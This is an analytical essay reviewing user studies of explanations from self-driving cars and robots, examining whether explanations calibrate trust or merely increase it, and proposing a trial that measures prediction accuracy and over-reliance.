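Better predictions and actions are useful, but more trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. Suppose a remote operator approves or rejects plans from delivery robots. Without explanations, the operator approves 90 per cent of the good plans and 50 per cent of the bad ones. With persuasive explanations, the operator approves all the good plans and 90 per cent of the bad ones.

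| Robots' plans | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90 good, 10 bad | 81 + 5 = 86 | 90 + 1 = 91 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 45 + 25 = 70 | 50 + 5 = 55 |

The explanations make the operator more trusting whether or not the robots are reliable, but they improve the operator's decisions only when the robots are reliable. Even then, the operator approves 9 bad plans instead of 5, and the overall improvement doesn't justify that if a bad plan can injure someone.

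Trust calibration means matching trust in a system to its reliability. People over-rely on a system when they accept its output even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is right. If a study reports only that trust rose, readers can't tell whether calibration improved or over-reliance increased.

### CEMA's effect on trust

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA's explanations in two online surveys. In the first, 54 people watched animations of the four driving scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scene they saw 10 explanations from a set of 30. That set contained 5 from CEMA and the 25 best-rated human ones. About half the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that the car had generated them.

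The statistical model in the paper's appendix gives these average ratings for people with no experience of self-driving cars.

| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA therefore did about as well as the best of the human writers, which is impressive for an automatic method, although the writers were not experts. According to the main text, CEMA had a significant advantage when its explanations were not in bold, but the appendix implies the reverse, because there the advantage disappears without the bold type. Knowing that an explanation came from the car raised its rating by 0.22, more than the gap between CEMA and the human writers in either row.

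To measure trust, the researchers asked how far people agreed with nine statements about self-driving cars. Half the participants answered before rating the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the group that answered afterwards (standard error 0.05, p < 0.05). The largest difference was for the statement that self-driving cars make predictable decisions, where average agreement was 3.10 in the group that answered before and 3.33 in the group that answered afterwards. Agreement that the cars are reliable and always correct hardly differed (2.30 and 2.32). This is sensible, since an explanation of one manoeuvre is weak evidence of general reliability. The researchers did not test whether participants had become better at predicting what the car would do.

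The rise cannot be credited to CEMA alone, because everyone who answered afterwards had also read human explanations. No group watched the drives without explanations, so the drives themselves may have contributed.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks from the p-value, because the model treats each person's nine answers as if they came from nine different people. Someone who feels safe in a self-driving car will probably also want to use one, so the answers are likely to be related. An average correlation of just 0.03 between one person's answers would raise the p-value above 0.05.

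Gyevnar and colleagues also found that people who gave CEMA's explanations higher ratings trusted self-driving cars more, whereas ratings of the human explanations were barely related to trust. They suggest that CEMA may be better than non-expert writers at building trust. However, half the participants reported their trust before seeing any explanations, so at least part of this link must come from people who already trusted the cars rating CEMA's explanations more highly.

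Trust stayed low in both groups. Several participants wrote that they wanted the car to drive more cautiously and not take risky gaps to save time. Explanations cannot resolve that complaint, and if the driving really is too risky, they should not make people trust the car more.

### Preferences between explanations

The largest differences in these studies are in which explanations people prefer. Nashed and colleagues showed 189 people in the United States and Canada three clips of simulated motorway driving. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations of what the car had done. Four came from the causal method, one for each kind of cause (state, reward, transition and value), and three from older methods that use rules of thumb. All seven followed the same template, "The car did this because...".

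People preferred each causal explanation to the older one of the same kind (p < 0.0001 for each), regardless of their age, gender or how often they drove. But they also preferred the older state-based explanation to the causal explanations based on reward and transition. So the topic of the explanation mattered as well as the method behind it, and people preferred hearing about the traffic to hearing about rewards or probabilities.

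Nashed and colleagues give an example of why the causal explanations did well. The older method's explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal method's explanation added that a collision was two seconds away in that lane and that the right lane was empty. Almost anyone would prefer the second explanation, but it also contains more information. A fairer test of causal reasoning would compare the causal explanation with an equally detailed one that gives the wrong causes.

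In 2025, Gyevnar and colleagues published a larger study of preferences, as part of research on how people attribute purpose to self-driving cars. They asked 54 people to explain a car's behaviour across 14 animated scenes. The prompts included questions about why the car chose its actions over others to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations.

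Explanations written for the prompts about purpose and influence were rated higher than the counterfactual ones. Whatever the prompt, the best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation seemed to be about the car's goals or intentions. Longer explanations were also rated higher. Whether the writers believed a human or a computer was driving made no difference.

The design favoured explanations by purpose. The writers knew the car's destination but the raters did not, so an explanation that mentioned the goal gave the raters new information. The counterfactual prompt was not a request for an explanation, and some replies to it, such as that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians, explain very little.

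To assess calibration, the researchers asked raters whether each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. The type of prompt had less than half as much effect on these answers as on the ratings of quality. The answers also reflect only people's own impressions. In earlier research that Gyevnar and colleagues cite, people judged a simple program that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. They found counterfactual explanations more satisfying, and those explanations also better helped them predict a system's decisions. Designers who dropped counterfactuals because of the driving ratings might therefore lose the explanations people learn most from.

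### Operators of underwater vehicles

Professional operators have more reason than online volunteers to understand a machine. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested 21 people who worked with autonomous underwater vehicles, in three groups of seven. Each person watched three videos of a mission in which an operator typed questions, such as why the vehicle was spiralling up, and a chat assistant answered from a tree of causes.

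| Assistant's answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.31 | 77% |
| One reason, in detail | 5.00 | 68% |
| Several reasons, briefly | 5.86 | 72% |

Brief answers with several reasons received the highest ratings for understanding, and that difference was statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not. In one video, the assistant's most likely reason changed as new data arrived. Operators who had heard only one reason saw the assistant contradict its earlier answer, which may be why their trust was lowest. Listing the alternatives with a level of confidence would prepare operators for such a change.

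Blumreiter and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explanations improved operators' understanding, while *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) describes the improvement as marginal. Even "marginal" overstates the result, because every group received explanations and the study could only compare styles. The operators also rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could explain the vehicle's behaviour correctly. The result helps in deciding how much detail to give experts, but it doesn't show that they are better off with the assistant than without it.

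### Finding out why a robot failed

Robot failures allow a much better test, because each has a correct diagnosis and a correct repair. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 non-experts a simulated robot that had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Participants chose a cause and a solution for six failures without help, then for twelve more. One group received no explanations for those twelve either. The other groups were told which action had failed, and some were also told why it had failed, the last step that had succeeded, or both.

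When the robot failed to pick up a milk carton, for example, some participants learned only that it could not find the object, while others also learned that the object was hidden from view. People who were told the cause improved more at diagnosis than people who were given no explanation or told only which action failed. They also improved more at choosing a solution than people given no explanation. Mentioning the previous step also helped, and the fullest explanations were especially helpful for faults inside the robot, which were not visible in the pictures.

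Telling people that the carton is hidden almost tells them the diagnosis, so choosing a solution is the harder test. On that test, Das and colleagues report a clear benefit over no explanation but not over naming the failed action. In another experiment, with 41 people, a neural network generated the explanations for a new setting, an office. These improved diagnosis about as much as hand-written ones, but their benefit for choosing a solution was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

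These experiments are good evidence that naming a cause helps people help a robot. They do not show that the robot needs a causal model, because the explanations came from people or from a network trained on examples people had labelled.

*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) also measured confidence. Its 238 participants watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing in five different ways, such as stopping because its battery was low. They chose a diagnosis and stated how confident they were in it before and after reading the robot's explanation.

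| What the robot explained | Correctness of diagnosis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only its goal | Little change | Little change |
| That it could not follow its path | Slightly lower | Little change |
| The same, with the steps before it stopped | Slightly lower | Higher |
| That it was low on power | Higher | Higher |
| That it was low on power, with the steps before it stopped | Higher | Higher |

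The two small falls in correctness could be chance. In the third row, which matters most, people became more confident without becoming more accurate. A list of events feels like an explanation even if it leaves out the cause. An operator who read such a list might make the wrong repair instead of asking for more information.

Trust was highest in the group that received both the cause and the steps. Robb and colleagues see this as a way to rebuild trust after an error, which is reasonable if the operator now knows that the robot needs charging. But participants had watched the robot fail in five of seven missions, so a general increase in trust is not obviously desirable. It would be better for the operator to trust the robot less when its battery is low.

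In Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues' (2023) *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a person and a robot filled a shelf together, and the robot explained its failures and how to resolve them. Success in resolving a failure depended on the type of failure as well as the level of explanation. People's satisfaction depended partly on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds, so a test with a single explanation may not predict how people will react to later ones.

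*REX* (2024) studied robots that cannot carry out a request and choose a different action instead. In its online study, people rated their trust and satisfaction higher when the robot explained its reasoning than when it disclosed only the type of conflict. The study did not measure whether the robot had chosen well, so the ratings are not evidence that the added trust was deserved.

### The cost of a wrong explanation

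*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) and *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describe the effects of errors in a self-driving car's explanations. Participants judged the car when its explanations were accurate, when they had some errors and when they had many, while the quality of the driving stayed the same. Average confidence in the car's driving fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 3.68 with some errors and 2.84 with many. Comfort, willingness to rely on the car and satisfaction with the explanations fell too.

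Participants had some reason to judge the car harshly, even though it drove equally well throughout. If a car says it is stopping for a pedestrian when there is only a lamp post, a passenger has good reason to worry about what else it has misidentified. This inference is sound if the explanation comes from the same perception software that controls the car, but not if a separate language model invented the pedestrian. A passenger cannot tell where the error came from, so unreliable explanations can make people reject a reliable car.

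People can react in this way only to errors they notice. If a car's explanation attributed a lane change to a slowing vehicle when the real cause was the car's route, a passenger who didn't notice the error would keep trusting the car.

Even when the explanations had no errors, participants' comfort with relying on the car was middling to low. They judged very poor explanations less harshly when the driving was difficult.

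### Evidence instead of answers

Miller (2023), an early advocate of contrastive explanation, criticizes how designers now use explanations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* argues that designers are trying to persuade users when they build systems that recommend a decision and then justify it. Some people ignore the advice, and others follow it even when it is wrong. An explanation does little about either problem if people do not think it through.

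Miller cites experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. When expert board-game players used an AI assistant, many did not really engage with its recommendations, and adding explanations did not help. In other experiments Miller cites, people became overconfident after reading explanations that contained no useful information. The inspection robot's list of events had a similar effect on confidence.

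Miller would have the system give evidence for and against each option that the person is considering, without necessarily recommending one. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put this into practice with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, it is

weight = ln [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose a remote operator has to judge whether a van at a side road is about to pull out. If 60 per cent of vans that pull out roll over the line beforehand, compared with 10 per cent of those that wait, then rolling over the line has a weight of ln 6, or about 1.8, in favour of the van pulling out. If 20 per cent of vans that pull out have their brake lights on, compared with 60 per cent of those that wait, then brake lights have a weight of ln ⅓, or about −1.1. If the two signs are independent, the weights add up to about 0.7, which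 doubles the odds that the van will pull out. The operator sees the evidence on both sides and can give less weight to the brake lights if the camera image is poor.

Le and colleagues tested the idea on house prices. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group made the most accurate decisions. It relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, but was slightly more likely to reject correct ones. For the operator with 100 plans, that would mean approving fewer bad plans but rejecting a few more good ones, which is worthwhile if bad plans are dangerous.

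Miller's argument is less convincing for autonomous systems. A passenger who asks why the car changed lanes has no decision to make, and a list of points for and against changing lanes would not show which of them caused the car to do it. The weight of evidence doesn't identify causes either. Brake lights are evidence that the van will wait, but disconnecting them would not make it pull out. During emergency braking, there is also no time to weigh the options. Miller accepts much of this, and recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

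*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term clinical case study, notes that the approach also takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations. Miller similarly reports that participants least liked designs that forced them to think before seeing the AI's answer, though these designs slightly reduced over-reliance.

The kitchen robot is the best counterexample to the general sceptical view. Its explanations gave people a fact they lacked, rather than a recommendation to accept, and people diagnosed more failures correctly as a result. Miller's criticism is strongest for a remote operator who must approve the car's next move. Even there, a causal model could supply much of the evidence by predicting what would probably happen if the car moved now or waited.

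### What a decisive trial would measure

A trial should compare explanations that name the real cause with explanations that are only plausible. Participants could supervise a real car on a test track and be able to stop any manoeuvre. The first group would receive only a description, such as "changing lanes". The second would receive a plausible reason written from the log, and the third would receive the real cause from a causal model. The fourth would see evidence for and against each manoeuvre before it began.

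The test drives should include many cases where the plausible reason and the real one differ. For example, the car could change lanes because of its route while the car ahead happened to slow down. After the drives, participants would predict, without explanations, whether the car would change lanes on the same route if the car ahead kept its speed. The testers could check each prediction by running the car's software.

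To measure how people act, the testers would plant faults in some of the car's plans and count how often people stopped the bad manoeuvres and how often they interrupted the good ones. They would need both counts because a single accuracy score would hide over-reliance, as it did for the operator whose score rose from 86 to 91. The testers should also record how long each decision took, and ask people to make the predictions again a month later to see what they remembered.

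Ratings of liking, trust and confidence would still be worth collecting to find out whether they predict performance. If the people who liked their explanations most were no better at spotting faults, researchers could stop treating preference surveys as evidence that explanations help.

Such a trial would not have to be enormous. To detect a rise from 70 to 80 per cent correct predictions with the usual statistical standards, each group needs about 290 independent answers. If each person makes 20 predictions, and one person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises to

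290 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 840 answers

or about 42 people per group. That is six times as many as in each group of underwater-vehicle operators, and about three times as many as in each group that diagnosed the kitchen robot.

If the group that received real causes predicted the car's behavior better than the group that received plausible reasons, there would be a strong case for giving passengers explanations from a causal model. If the two groups did equally well, even on drives where the plausible reasons differed from the real causes, designers would have to justify the model by its value to engineers and investigators, who would still need the real causes.
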